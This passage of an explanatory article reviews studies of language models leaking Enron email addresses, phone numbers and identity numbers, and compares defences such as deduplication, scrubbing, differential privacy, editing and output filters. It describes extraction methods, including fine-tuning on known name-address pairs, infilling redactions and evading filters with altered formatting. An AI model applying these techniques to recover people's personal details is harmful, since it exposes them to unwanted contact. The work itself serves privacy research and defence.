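Luo and colleagues conclude that leakage of this kind poses little practical risk. Still, an unwanted message can reach someone whether the model memorised their address or guessed it correctly. If a stranger knows where Mira works, the model adds little, because the simple naming rule finds her address about as often as GPT-4 did. Removing her emails from the training data would not prevent the guess, but it would prevent a model from giving out her phone number, unless the number also appeared elsewhere in the data.

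## What happens when a model is trained further, or trained directly on email?

Developers pretrain most released language models on a huge amount of general text, such as the Pile, and then usually train them further, for example to follow instructions. If the pretraining data included the Enron emails, this later training can change how many of the addresses in them the model gives out, even when the new data is unrelated to email. A company can also train a model directly on emails, which causes far more leakage. After five passes over 10,000 Enron messages, one model correctly completed 36 per cent of the email addresses in a test.

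### Later training on unrelated facts

Zhang and Mireshghallah further trained the three models whose baseline results appear in the previous section. They used 1,052 short factual questions with answers from Wikipedia, none of which involved email addresses.

They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and training makes the better ones more likely. The model answered each question 16 times. An answer scored 1 if it contained the correct fact, 0.1 if it did not, and 0 if it was empty. Each score was then compared with the others for the same question:

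advantage = (score − average of the 16 scores) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 scores

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. If four of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, the scores are equal and the question has no effect. The method therefore mainly makes answers the model already gives some of the time more likely.

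Before and after this training, the researchers prompted the models to give the irregular addresses of the same 200 Enron employees and to list any Enron addresses the models had memorised.

| Model | Named people: before | Named people: after | Real addresses listed: before | Real addresses listed: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 200 | 10 of 200 | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 of 200 | 27 of 200 | 5 | 65 |
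| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 of 200 | 74 of 200 | 50 | 83 |

Zhang and Mireshghallah propose that the models had memorised these addresses in pretraining, and that training them to recall rare facts made other stored information easier to retrieve. The best support comes from DeepSeek-V3.1, which refused about 9 per cent of requests both before and after the training, so its improvement did not come from refusing less. The share of genuine addresses in its lists stayed at 82 per cent, which suggests that it was not just guessing more. The two Qwen models improved less, and part of their improvement may have come from refusing less, as their refusals fell by five or six percentage points.

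The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The researchers tested each model repeatedly during training and reported results for the version that recovered the most addresses, which tends to overstate the gain. They also gave full marks to any answer that contained the correct fact, so a model could learn to list several candidates. If it did the same with email addresses, it would have more chances to be right. The paper does not report how many addresses each answer contained.

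The training data was also closer to the test than the paper suggests. Zhang and Mireshghallah describe the questions as free of personal information, but one of their examples asks for a named person's birthday. Recalling a person's date of birth from their name is similar to recalling their address. A comparison with training on mathematics problems would show whether any reinforcement learning has this effect, or only reinforcement learning on facts about people and things.

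### Bringing back addresses that seemed forgotten

An earlier study, *The Janus Interface* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023), reported much larger increases, but it used real email addresses as training data. It studied whether someone who already knows a few people's addresses could recover others by fine-tuning a model on the known ones. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset.

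Researchers did not know whether the training data for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, included the Enron emails, so they first trained it on half of them. They then trained it on Wikipedia articles until it seemed to have forgotten the emails. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 30 pairs of names and addresses from the emails and asked it for other people's addresses.

| GPT-2 model | All addresses: before | All addresses: after | Addresses outside Enron: before | Addresses outside Enron: after |
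|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 0.04% | 27.65% | 0.03% | 1.42% |
| 774 million | 0.07% | 32.10% | 0.31% | 2.30% |
| 1.6 billion | 0.11% | 35.19% | 0.19% | 3.71% |

Most of the increase disappears when Enron's own addresses are left out. Thirty examples are enough to teach a model Enron's naming pattern, and it can then guess many other addresses. Even one example raised the middle-sized model to 15.47 per cent. The increase for outside addresses is better evidence that the models are recovering memorised addresses. The largest model gave about 122 outside addresses correctly, up from about 6.

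Chen and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity at each stage. Training on Wikipedia changed the patterns associated with the name-address pairs mainly in the last layer, and fine-tuning on a few pairs largely restored the earlier patterns. The researchers argue that the model had kept most of the information but lost the ability to output it. The results fit this explanation, but they do not show that the model kept individual addresses, because general knowledge of how names map to addresses could survive in the same way.

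In the study, GPT-3.5 gave 699 of 1,000 Enron addresses correctly after fine-tuning on ten pairs through OpenAI's public service. The researchers did not separate regular from irregular addresses in this test. As the previous section described, a simple naming rule based on a few examples can find nearly half of a group of addresses, so many of the 699 were probably guesses.

The same method recovered no Enron addresses from Meta's Llama 2, even with 100 pairs. Chen and colleagues suggest that Meta had removed the Enron emails from the model's training data. That would explain why Llama 2 had not memorised the addresses, but a model that had learned the naming pattern should still have guessed some of them. The result may therefore reflect a problem with the fine-tuning, in which case it is weak evidence about what Llama 2 had memorised.

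Three years later, Li and colleagues added a control that Chen and colleagues lacked. They trained two copies of a GPT-2 model on name-address pairs from the Enron emails, but left 100 target pairs out of one copy's training data. They then trained both copies on Wikipedia text. Next, they had the first copy generate its own name-address pairs, without checking whether they were correct, and used 50 of them to train a small set of additional parameters, which they attached to both copies.

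| Copy of the model | Target addresses before | Target addresses after |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the 100 targets | 42% | 63% |
| Not trained on the targets | 13% | 13% |

The 13 per cent must be guesses, which is unsurprising because Li and colleagues created each name from the address itself, so that mira.oakes@example.com would belong to "Mira Oakes". Guessing alone does not explain the rise from 42 to 63 per cent, because the additional parameters did not help the second copy. However, those parameters were trained to fit the first copy and might have worked less well on any other model. A stricter control would be to train a separate set for the second copy.

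Recovery did not depend on using the targets' names. The first copy still reached 57 per cent when the generated pairs contained only people absent from all the earlier training. A released model that leaks little in a test may therefore leak more after fine-tuning, even if the person fine-tuning it has no private data.

### Small models trained on one person's emails

Before large language models were in wide use, researchers had shown that a model trained directly on emails could reveal the emails' contents. For *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini, Liu and colleagues selected Enron employees who had sent at least one identity or credit card number by email, and trained a separate small model on each person's sent messages. They removed attachments, automatic messages and the quoted text in replies, which left 1.7 to 5.6 megabytes per person.

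To measure memorisation, they ranked every possible number of the right form by the probability the model gave it, and calculated how far up the list the real one came:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the real secret)

A nine-digit US social security number has a billion possible values, so its maximum exposure is about 30. For a sixteen-digit card number, the maximum is about 53. The researchers estimated exposure with a method that can give values slightly above these limits.

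The researchers listed ten secrets and extracted three within hours: two of the four card numbers, with exposures of 52 and 48, and one of the six social security numbers, with an exposure of 32. Another social security number was not extracted, but its exposure of 22 means that it ranked among the model's roughly 250 most likely candidates out of a billion. Someone with another way to check those candidates could find the right one.

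These models were tiny by current standards, and each was trained repeatedly on one person's messages. But Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation was not simply a result of training for too long. In a separate experiment, they added a random number to a small collection of news articles and measured its exposure as training progressed. Exposure was already rising after one pass through the data and peaked when the model was best at predicting new text, so stopping at that point would not have prevented memorisation.

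The amount of other training data made a large difference. The researchers ran a similar test on Gmail's Smart Compose feature, which learned from the emails of millions of users. They added random phrases to its training data of over a billion sequences. A phrase that appeared only once had no measurable effect on the model. One that appeared 10,000 times had an exposure of only 10, which made it about 1,000 times as likely as a comparable random phrase but still far from extractable. But Smart Compose had only millions of parameters, so this result offers limited reassurance about models a thousand times larger.

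### GPT-3 trained on Enron emails

In 2023 a company could pay OpenAI to fine-tune GPT-3 on its own documents, without access to the model. *Does fine-tuning GPT-3 with the OpenAI API leak personally-identifiable information?* (Sun, Zemour and colleagues, 2023) used this service to train two versions of GPT-3 on Enron emails, each for a plausible office task.

The first version sorted emails into seven folders. It was supposed to output only a folder name, but it wrote longer text when the researchers left out the marker that normally ended each prompt. They collected 1,800 outputs, half prompted with random web text and half with an empty prompt. After removing anything that GPT-3 also wrote before fine-tuning, they found 256 details that matched the emails.

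Only 51 of these were people's names. The others included 92 organisations, places, sums of money and dates, so most were not personal information in the usual sense. All of these details together made up about 4 per cent of such details in the training emails, and only about one in 40 of the details that the model produced was real. Still, the result shows that even a model designed to output a label can leak text from its training data.

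The second version wrote the body of an email from its subject line. It trained on 149 emails and reproduced about 28 per cent of the details in them when given those emails' subject lines. With subject lines from 255 other emails, it still reproduced 26 per cent. Sun and colleagues conclude that an ordinary user writing a new message could easily come across details from someone else's.

Chance matches may also explain the small gap between these two figures. This time the researchers did not remove details that GPT-3 would have written without fine-tuning, and a common first name or a round sum of money could match the training emails by chance whatever the subject line. The 28 per cent is therefore an upper estimate of what the model learned from the 149 emails. The paper's text and table disagree about which set of prompts produced the larger share of real details, giving 6 and 13 per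 cent in opposite order.

Other private text leaks after fine-tuning too. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on medical questions and answers leaked more personal details than the original models in nearly every setting. Someone who knew only a patient's symptoms could recover email addresses about as well as someone who had the full text with the personal details blacked out.

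### Models that fill gaps from both sides

Ordinary language models generate text from left to right, so they cannot directly use the text that follows a missing phone number to predict it. Diffusion language models start with a text in which some or all of the tokens are hidden, and fill in the gaps over many steps, in any order, using the words on both sides.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) compared two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, with the similarly sized 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They trained each model for five passes on 10,000 Enron emails, then tested it on short excerpts with an email address missing.

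| What the test used | Llama 2 | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text before the address | 35.9% | 16.3% | 2.9% |
| The same, choosing the candidate out of 16 that best fit the text after it | 49.9% | 23.4% | 4.7% |
| The text on both sides, with only the address hidden | – | 40.5% | 10.8% |

Diffusion models look much safer when a test gives them only the text before an address. With text on both sides, LLaDA recovered more than twice as many addresses, and slightly more than Llama 2 did from the preceding text alone. Llama 2 still had the highest rate when it could choose among 16 candidates. The results show that the usual test underestimates how much diffusion models leak, but not that they leak more overall.

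An organisation might realistically train a model on its emails and later have to publish a redacted copy of them. Anyone with both the model and the copy could then ask the model to fill in each redaction from the text on either side. After training on the emails, LLaDA filled in 28.9 per cent of phone numbers correctly and Dream 35.8 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent or less for both models before that training.

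Wang and Asokan also tested LLaDA on Enron emails that it had not trained on. When half of the tokens in a 100-token excerpt were hidden, it recovered at most 0.12 per cent of the email addresses, compared with 1.95 to 6.33 per cent for emails in its training data. They report no such control for the test that hid only the address, so some of the 40.5 per cent recovered in that test may be guesses based on the visible text.

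In a last experiment, the researchers trained LLaDA further on general instructions and answers. It then recovered fewer email addresses from the Enron messages, but about as many phone numbers as before. Zhang and Mireshghallah found the opposite for email addresses. The two studies used different models and different kinds of further training, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Wang and Asokan suggest that later training changes how a model handles ordinary language, which email addresses resemble and phone numbers do not.

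Work on models' internal activity may help explain why so many personal details can become easier or harder to extract at once. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) found that a single fixed adjustment to a fine-tuned model's internal activity often made it output more real details of one type. This suggests that those details share a route to the output, wherever each one is stored.

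### Which results apply to models trained on the Pile?

The high rates in the fine-tuning experiments do not apply to models that trained on the Enron emails only as part of the Pile. Wang and Asokan used only the emails in the final stage of training, and each model processed them five times in close succession. In the Pile, the emails are scattered among far more text of other kinds. Fine-tuning also comes after pretraining, and Wei and colleagues found that models memorise material from late in training best.

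Fine-tuning on Enron emails seems to have made GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters produce at least several times as many real addresses, though the model had already trained on the emails once. Makhlouf and colleagues prompted the original model with an empty email header and got an average of 7 real Enron addresses per 5,000 prompts. At that rate, 200,000 prompts would produce at most 280 different addresses. Marchyok and colleagues fine-tuned the same model for four passes on part of the Enron corpus, and 200,000 outputs generated without any prompt text contained 2,428 addresses from the training emails. The comparison is rough because the studies used different settings and checked the outputs against different lists of addresses.

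The finding that memorisation begins early in training also applies to training on the Pile, at least qualitatively. Memorisation does not require dozens of passes over the data or an obviously overtrained model. The Pile also contains many copies of each email, which partly makes up for the small number of training passes.

The evidence on forgotten addresses is harder to apply. Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues imitated pretraining by fine-tuning a model on the emails and then briefly on Wikipedia. Real pretraining mixes the emails with far more text, which may erase more or leave different traces. Zhang and Mireshghallah used models with real pretraining, but outsiders don't know how many copies of the emails the pretraining data contained. The smallest of these models, the closest in size to GPT-J and the larger Pythia models, produced only 10 of 200 addresses even after the additional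 training.

None of these three studies tested GPT-J, GPT-Neo or Pythia. Running the reinforcement learning experiment on them would allow a stricter control. Researchers could use irregular addresses that appear only in the headers missing from the Pile, after checking that they do not occur in the rest of the Pile.

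## What reduces the leakage, and at what cost?

A developer can reduce leakage by changing the training data, the training method or the finished model. The most thorough option is to leave the Enron emails out of the training data. Editing can help if a model has already trained on them. Researchers edited GPT-J so that it no longer completed any of 537 email addresses it had previously leaked, but editing works only for addresses that someone has already found. Removing duplicates from the training data is the most common recommendation, but tests on the Pile models have shown little benefit so far.

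### Leaving the emails out

A model cannot memorise an email that is missing from its training data, and the Enron emails make up only 0.14 per cent of the Pile. Omitting them would probably make a model somewhat worse at office email. Gao and colleagues compared a model trained on the Pile with one trained on web pages, but their comparison does not show how much worse, because the two training sets differed in many other ways.

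Leaving the Enron corpus out of the training data doesn't remove copies of the emails elsewhere in that data. The developer would also have to search the web pages and GitHub files for reposted emails, and even then a former employee's phone number may remain on a page unrelated to Enron. A model trained without any of the emails can still guess addresses that follow a common pattern. Omitting the corpus from future training also does nothing about GPT-J, GPT-Neo and Pythia, which anyone can already download.

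A developer might instead remove only the emails that a model would memorise, using a smaller model to find them with less compute. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on the Pythia models in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. The 1-billion-parameter model had memorised only 51 per cent of the passages that the 12-billion-parameter model memorised, and even the 6.9-billion-parameter model missed a fifth of them.

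Testing the largest model early in its training worked no better. About a sixth of the way through, it could reproduce only half of the passages it had already seen that it would reproduce at the end. A small or partly trained model's failure to reproduce a text is therefore poor evidence that the text is safe to include.

### Removing duplicates

Because models memorise repeated text best, removing copies should help the people whose details occur most often. The Pythia models allow a direct test because EleutherAI trained each of the eight sizes twice, once on the ordinary Pile and once on a deduplicated version. Deduplication cut the dataset from about 300 billion tokens to 207 billion, according to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024).

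EleutherAI used a method called MinHash, which breaks each document into short overlapping pieces and estimates how many of them two documents share:

similarity = pieces found in both documents ÷ distinct pieces found in either

The deduplication method compares short fingerprints of the documents, which is much faster than comparing the full texts. Maricato gives the similarity threshold for a duplicate as 0.87.

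A second copy of an email in another folder has a similarity of 1, so the method removes it. A reply that quotes the whole of an earlier message counts as a duplicate only if its new text is less than about 15 per cent as long as the quoted text. Replies with more new text stay in the dataset, along with the quoted message and any phone number in it. Two emails that share only a signature have a similarity close to zero, so both stay.

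*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) confirms that some repeated passages remain after deduplication. Its experiments include 32-token passages that occur more than five times in the deduplicated Pile and that Pythia models can reproduce.

In the earlier example of Mira Oakes, the collection held 20 files containing her phone number 28 times. If each new message is long enough to avoid removal, deduplication leaves four files containing the number six times. This should make the number less likely to leak, because the models rarely output addresses that occurred only a few times.

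Deduplication did not reduce leakage in Maricato's test. He ran the ordinary and deduplicated versions of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the same 500 documents from the Pile. The ordinary model leaked the email address or phone number in 12.8 per cent of them and the deduplicated model in 14.0 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Biderman and colleagues, however, found slightly less memorisation in the deduplicated models overall.

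These comparisons probably understate what deduplication could do for the Enron emails. EleutherAI trained both versions on about 300 billion tokens, so the deduplicated models made roughly one and a half passes over their smaller dataset. This repetition may have offset some of the benefit. A sample of 500 documents could also miss a reduction of a few percentage points. Most importantly, Maricato drew his documents from the whole Pile. More than half of the Enron emails are near-duplicates, so deduplication could help more with them than with most of the dataset.

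Deduplication takes computing time but removes little useful text. A stricter version could also remove repeated passages inside documents, such as signatures and quoted messages, but it would leave gaps in some emails and still miss a phone number that appears in differently worded sentences.

### Blacking out names and numbers

Scrubbing uses a program to find personal details in the training data and replace each one with a placeholder. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 models fine-tuned on Enron emails, court cases and reviews of healthcare providers. Their scrubber combined two automatic taggers and searched for 21 types of personal detail.

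The clearest results come from the court cases, where a model trained on the original text produced 23 per cent of the personal details in its training data and a model trained on the scrubbed text produced none. But the researchers used the same taggers to scrub the text and to measure the leakage, so any detail the taggers missed could stay in the training data and appear in the model's output without being counted as a leak.

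Such taggers have missed personal details in other tests. Lukas and colleagues cite one on medical records, in which a tagger found 97 per cent of names but only 80 per cent of the numbers that identify care units. In another test, a tagger trained on hand-labelled examples found 84 to 93 per cent of personal details, and one without such training found 77 per cent.

Repetition makes it harder to remove a detail completely. Suppose a tagger finds 97 per cent of all occurrences and its mistakes are independent of one another. For a phone number that occurs 50 times, the chance that it misses at least one is

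1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 78 per cent

On average, however, only one or two of the 50 occurrences would remain, and a model is much less likely to memorise those. An unusually formatted signature is the greater danger, because its text is the same every time and a tagger that misses it once may miss it in every email.

Scrubbers also miss descriptions that identify someone without a name or number. Lukas and colleagues note that gender, birth date and postal code together identify between 63 and 87 per cent of people in the United States. No public tagger recognises a description of someone's appearance as a personal detail.

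Scrubbing made the model worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, rose from 9 to 16 on court cases. Much of this increase reflects the model's inability to predict names it never learned. When the researchers masked the personal details for the unprotected model too, its perplexity rose to 14.

A gentler method replaces each person's name with their own code, used throughout the data. This preserves more of the meaning, because a model can still learn who replied to whom. But anyone who works out who a code refers to in one email can recognise that person wherever the code appears.

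### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. For emails, a record is normally a single message. Suppose a developer trains one model with a particular email and another without it. For any possible result, such as a model that outputs a certain phone number, the guarantee is

probability with the email ≤ exp(ε) × probability without it + δ

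Here exp(ε) is 2.718… raised to the power ε (epsilon). A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails. To provide this protection, the training program calculates the change each record would make to the model's parameters, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total.

Lukas and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on the Enron emails with ε set to 8, which is similar to the values Apple and Google have used in products. The table shows the results for the 774-million-parameter model.

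| Test | Ordinary training | With differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training details produced from an empty prompt | 7.23% | 2.31% |
| Missing name restored from the text around it | 12.68% | 0.55% |
| Missing detail chosen from about 100 candidates | 50.50% | 3.78% |

Differential privacy greatly reduced leakage in all three tests, and some of the remaining leaks may have been guessed rather than memorised. The researchers never saw the protected model produce a real Enron phone number, but it did produce real email addresses, which are easier to guess. They discarded details that GPT-2 also produced before fine-tuning, but the model could still have guessed some from a naming pattern it learned during fine-tuning.

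The guarantee weakens when a person's details occur in several records. If Mira's number occurs in k emails, we can imagine removing them one at a time. Each removal can change the probability by a factor of up to exp(ε), so removing all k can change it by a factor of up to

exp(ε) × exp(ε) × … × exp(ε) = exp(kε)

The limit of ε for one record has become k times ε. Suppose that a model trained without any of the emails would write Mira's ten-digit number with a probability of 1 in 10 billion. With ε = 8, and leaving out δ, the guarantee allows the following:

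| Emails containing the number | Limit (kε) | Largest increase allowed | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | about 3,000 times | 1 in 3.4 million |
| 2 | 16 | about 9 million times | 1 in 1,100 |
| 3 | 24 | about 26 billion times | no effective limit |

Once the number occurs in three emails, the guarantee no longer rules out a model that always outputs it. Including δ would weaken the limits further, because the δ term also grows with k. These are worst-case limits, and the Enron results show that actual leakage can be far lower. But more than half of the Enron addresses in the Pile occur at least six times, so the formal guarantee gives their owners little protection.

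Differential privacy can protect the people who supplied the data without protecting the people it describes. In an example from Lukas and colleagues, a small group shares the news of Jane's illness. Differential privacy can hide whether any one of them contributed a message, but it doesn't necessarily hide the illness. A developer could protect all the emails about Jane as a group, but would first have to find them, and protecting large groups requires much more noise. Deduplication helps by reducing the number of emails in the group, although quoted replies and signatures remain.

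In Lukas and colleagues' test on court cases, differential privacy raised perplexity from 9 to 14. The loss in performance is a greater obstacle when a developer trains a model from scratch, and Biderman and colleagues report that this is why few developers of large language models use the method. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters and was then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Google judged it about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. Its guarantee has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. For a detail spread over six sequences, the limit would be 12, which allows a 160,000-fold increase in probability.

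### Retraining without some people's details

If someone asks a developer to remove their emails after training, the most complete response is to delete the emails and retrain the model. Retraining is expensive, and it can expose other people's details. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) showed this exposure in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, using a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They then gave it 25,000 short prompts taken from web pages and recorded which of the addresses it produced.

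Next they deleted those addresses from the training data, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the same prompts. The model now produced new addresses instead of the deleted ones. They had to delete and retrain four times before the prompts produced no more addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

Retraining a model normally causes some variation, so the researchers also trained five new models on the full data. In every comparison, the models trained after a deletion leaked more new addresses than these did. The newly exposed addresses had already been unusually easy for the original model to predict. Borkar and colleagues conclude that these addresses were close to leaking from the start, and that deleting the most exposed group caused the next to leak.

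Adding more people's details had a larger effect. The researchers trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses, from a tenth to all of them. When the models chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, the one trained on half the addresses leaked 57 and the one trained on all of them leaked 283. Most of this increase came from having more addresses to leak, but addresses already in the data also leaked more often. The first tenth leaked up to about 7.5 times as often when the training data included all the others.

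In a further experiment, the model output some addresses only after it had trained on later text. Borkar and colleagues identified 177 of these cases and repeated the training without any later text containing similar names. The model then output only 10 of these addresses. An email to another Mira could therefore make Mira Oakes's address easier to extract.

Guessing may account for part of these increases. The experiments also used fine-tuning on a small dataset, so the size of the effect in a model trained on the Pile is unknown. But they show that a developer who grants a removal request should test the new model for everyone else's details as well as the removed ones.

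### Editing the finished model

Editing changes some of a model's parameters directly, without retraining it. Two related groups have tested this on GPT-J, using the Enron addresses. Both build on the idea that certain layers work like a lookup table. Such a layer takes in one pattern of internal activity (the key) and returns another (the value), which pushes the model towards particular tokens. If W is the layer's matrix of parameters, k a key and v its value, then Wk = v.

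To remove an address, the researchers choose a new value, v*, that leads to a harmless placeholder such as mail@domain.com. They then calculate the new grid, W′, that minimises

sum of (W′k − v)² over other stored keys + sum of (W′k − v*)² over the keys to change

The first part preserves the model's other knowledge, and the second makes the model return the placeholder. The problem has an exact solution, so a computer can apply hundreds of changes at once.

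Venditti, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Data Privacy in Large Language Models through Private Association Editing*, tried to break a model's link between a name and an email address. They took the keys for their edit from sentences such as "The mail address of Mira Oakes is". Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025), in *Private Memorization Editing*, took theirs from the 200 tokens before the address in the training data, and spread the edit over all the layers. They also tested DeMem, an unlearning method that trains a model further and rewards it for paraphrasing memorised text instead of repeating it.

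| Training text in the prompt | Addresses leaked before | After editing by name | After editing by training text | After unlearning (DeMem) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 353 | 173 | 1 | 25 |
| 100 tokens | 476 | 256 | 1 | 33 |
| 200 tokens | 537 | 325 | 0 | 33 |

With 200-token prompts, editing by name removed about 40 per cent of the leaks. Venditti and colleagues write that it anonymised 60.52 per cent of the addresses, but by their own counts this is the share that still leaked. The most successful prompt that contained only a name produced 46 correct addresses after the edit, down from 68.

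The choice of key seems to explain most of the difference between the two methods. Both groups also tested MEMIT, an older editing method. It left 368 of the 537 leaks when the key came from a sentence with the person's name, and none when the key came from the training text. Ruzzetti and colleagues' own method was about as effective as MEMIT with keys from the training text, but it changed the model's other output less.

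Ruzzetti and colleagues then used a single edit to remove all the email addresses, phone numbers and web links that GPT-J had leaked. Leaks fell from 2,655 to 5 across all the prompts taken from training text, and from 114 to 0 across those that used names. The edited model produced no new details that were correct, so the edit avoided the side effect that Borkar and colleagues found with retraining. GPT-J's scores on standard tests hardly changed, except that its perplexity on one word-prediction test rose from 5.96 to 6.48.

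Careless editing can ruin a model. When Venditti and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to replace the addresses, GPT-J's accuracy on a word-prediction test fell from 60 per cent to zero. DeMem did less damage than fine-tuning but more than Ruzzetti and colleagues' method.

The near-perfect results apply only to details that the developer already knows. The researchers tested about 3,200 of the more than 86,000 addresses that GPT-J could have memorised. They also used the same passages to edit the model and check the result. Most of the addresses occur in several emails, and a passage from another email might still lead the model to output them. Ruzzetti and colleagues leave repeated attempts at the same address for future research. Luo and colleagues question whether the model had memorised the edited addresses or only guessed them.

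Details removed by editing may also be recoverable. Patil and colleagues recovered edited facts from GPT-J by rewording the questions, according to Venditti and colleagues. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, a model produced addresses it seemed to have forgotten after it was trained on a few others. A convincing test of editing would therefore include reworded prompts, many attempts and further fine-tuning.

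### Filtering what the model writes

A filter checks the model's output and leaves the model itself unchanged. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) tests a filter called MemFree, which replaces any token that would complete a long enough match with the training data. This blocks every exact copy above a set length. It also reduced near copies, slightly more in GPT-Neo than in Pythia, but did not eliminate them.

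Cooper and colleagues found passages that a model had no chance of producing exactly but produced with slight changes more than 85 per cent of the time. A filter for exact copies would miss these and the Enron emails that came out only as near copies. Someone could also try to avoid the filter by asking for the text in capitals or with unusual spacing.

Personal details are also hard to filter because they are short. A filter that blocks only long matches would stop a copied email but let through a phone number from it. Maricato suggests checking the output against a list of known sensitive details instead. This could work well for phone numbers if the filter ignores spaces and punctuation. But the developer would have to compile and protect a large list of personal details, and a user who sees an address blocked may conclude that it is on the list.

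Maricato tried a wide range of settings for how randomly Pythia chooses its words, and they made little difference to how much training text came out.

Filters work only while the developer controls access to the model. A company that offers a model through its own website can check every answer. Anyone who downloads GPT-J or Pythia can run it without the filter.

### Comparing the defences

The figures below come from different tests, so they cannot rank the defences.

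| Defence | Evidence | Cost | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the emails out | Indirect: the largest Pythia model completed none of the control emails | 0.14% of the Pile's training data, and probably weaker performance on office email | Copies elsewhere and guessable addresses |
| Deduplication | 12.8% of documents leaked without it and 14.0% with it (Maricato) | Computing time | Details in quoted replies and signatures |
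| Scrubbing | Details extracted from court cases fell from 23% to 0%, as measured by the scrubber's own taggers (Lukas and colleagues) | Perplexity rose from 9 to 16 | Details the taggers miss, and identifying descriptions |
| Differential privacy | Details extracted from Enron emails fell from 7.2% to 2.3% (Lukas and colleagues) | Perplexity on court cases rose from 9 to 14 | Details that occur in many records |
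| Retraining after removal | New addresses kept appearing until the fourth retraining (Borkar and colleagues) | A new training run each time | Other people's details |
| Unlearning (DeMem) | Leaked addresses fell from 537 to 33 (Ruzzetti and colleagues) | More damage to the model than editing | Some of the targeted addresses, and any not targeted |
| Editing | Leaked addresses fell from 537 to 325 (Venditti and colleagues) or to 0 (Ruzzetti and colleagues) | Small changes to other output | Details nobody has found, and possibly edited ones after new prompts or fine-tuning |
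| Output filter | Blocks all exact copies above a set length | Checking every output, and sometimes keeping a list of sensitive details | Near copies, short details and anything from a downloaded model |

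## Does it matter for privacy that the emails were already public?

Anyone can download and read the Enron corpus, so a model that repeats one of the emails rarely reveals a secret. But the people in the corpus did not agree to its publication, and a model passes on their details differently from an archive. European data protection law still protects personal details after they are published. Regulators disagree about whether a model that can output such details also contains them, which affects whether people can have their details removed.

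### The case that little is at stake

Someone with the corpus on a laptop can search for a name and within seconds find every message that mentions it. A model is a much worse tool for this. The Pile models output only a small share of the addresses in their training data, and their answers are usually wrong when the prompt contains only a person's name. A stranger would often need the corpus to tell real addresses from invented ones, and would then have little reason to use the model.

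The details are also old, since most of the messages date from 2000 to 2002. Enron's addresses presumably no longer reach the people who used them, and many of the phone numbers will now belong to someone else. EDRM's *Still on Dial-Up* argues that people should stop using the corpus as test data because it is so dated.

Some people also think that employees should not expect privacy in work email. A listener commenting on an episode of the podcast 99% Invisible about the emails wrote that people who wanted privacy should have used personal accounts. This argument is reasonable for much of the corpus, such as the job titles and office numbers that people put in their signatures so that others can contact them.

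These arguments work well against the fear that a stranger will use GPT-J to track down a former Enron trader, but less well for details that do not go out of date, such as birth dates and social security numbers. The argument about work email also fails for outsiders, some of whom wrote to friends at Enron about their private lives. Techdirt's *Personal Emails To And From Enron Employees Online For Everyone To See* (2003) describes intimate messages of this kind in the first online release.

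### What the people in the corpus agreed to

The Commission made the decision to publish the emails, and Enron was in the best position to object. Andrew Napolitano, a legal analyst for Fox News, said at the time that the company had handed over its hard drives without a subpoena and had not opposed publication. Individuals had less than three weeks to ask for details to be left out.

Little published evidence shows how the people in the corpus feel about its reuse. The original release upset the executive and the job candidate whom MIT Technology Review described. The executive recalled that "LTOL", short for "let's take this offline", became popular in office email in the years after Enron, which suggests that the release made some people more careful about what they wrote. These reactions came years before the Pile, so they are only indirect evidence of what the same people would think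 of a model trained on their messages.

The documented harms also come from the release of the emails. The experiments in earlier sections measured only what models output, so they cannot show whether a model has ever harmed anyone by reproducing an Enron email.

People have found many other uses for the emails. One is *The Good Life*, an artwork exhibited by the New Museum that sends subscribers 225,000 Enron emails in their original order over seven years. The museum describes the dataset as a record of people's lives and work. The artwork exposes far more of any one person's messages than a model does, so anyone who objects only to the model needs to explain what makes it different.

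### Publication for one purpose

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers one explanation in her 2004 theory of contextual integrity. She rejects a simple division between private and public information. In her view, people share information under the norms of a particular setting, such as a workplace or a doctor's surgery, and a new use threatens privacy if it breaks those norms. To compare two uses, she looks at who the information is about, what kind of information it is, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms.

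Suppose Mira Oakes emails her manager to say she needs an operation, and gives her home number, 555-0142. The person and the information are the same in every row of the table, but the rest changes.

| Use | Sender | Recipient | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original email | Mira | Her manager | To plan for her absence |
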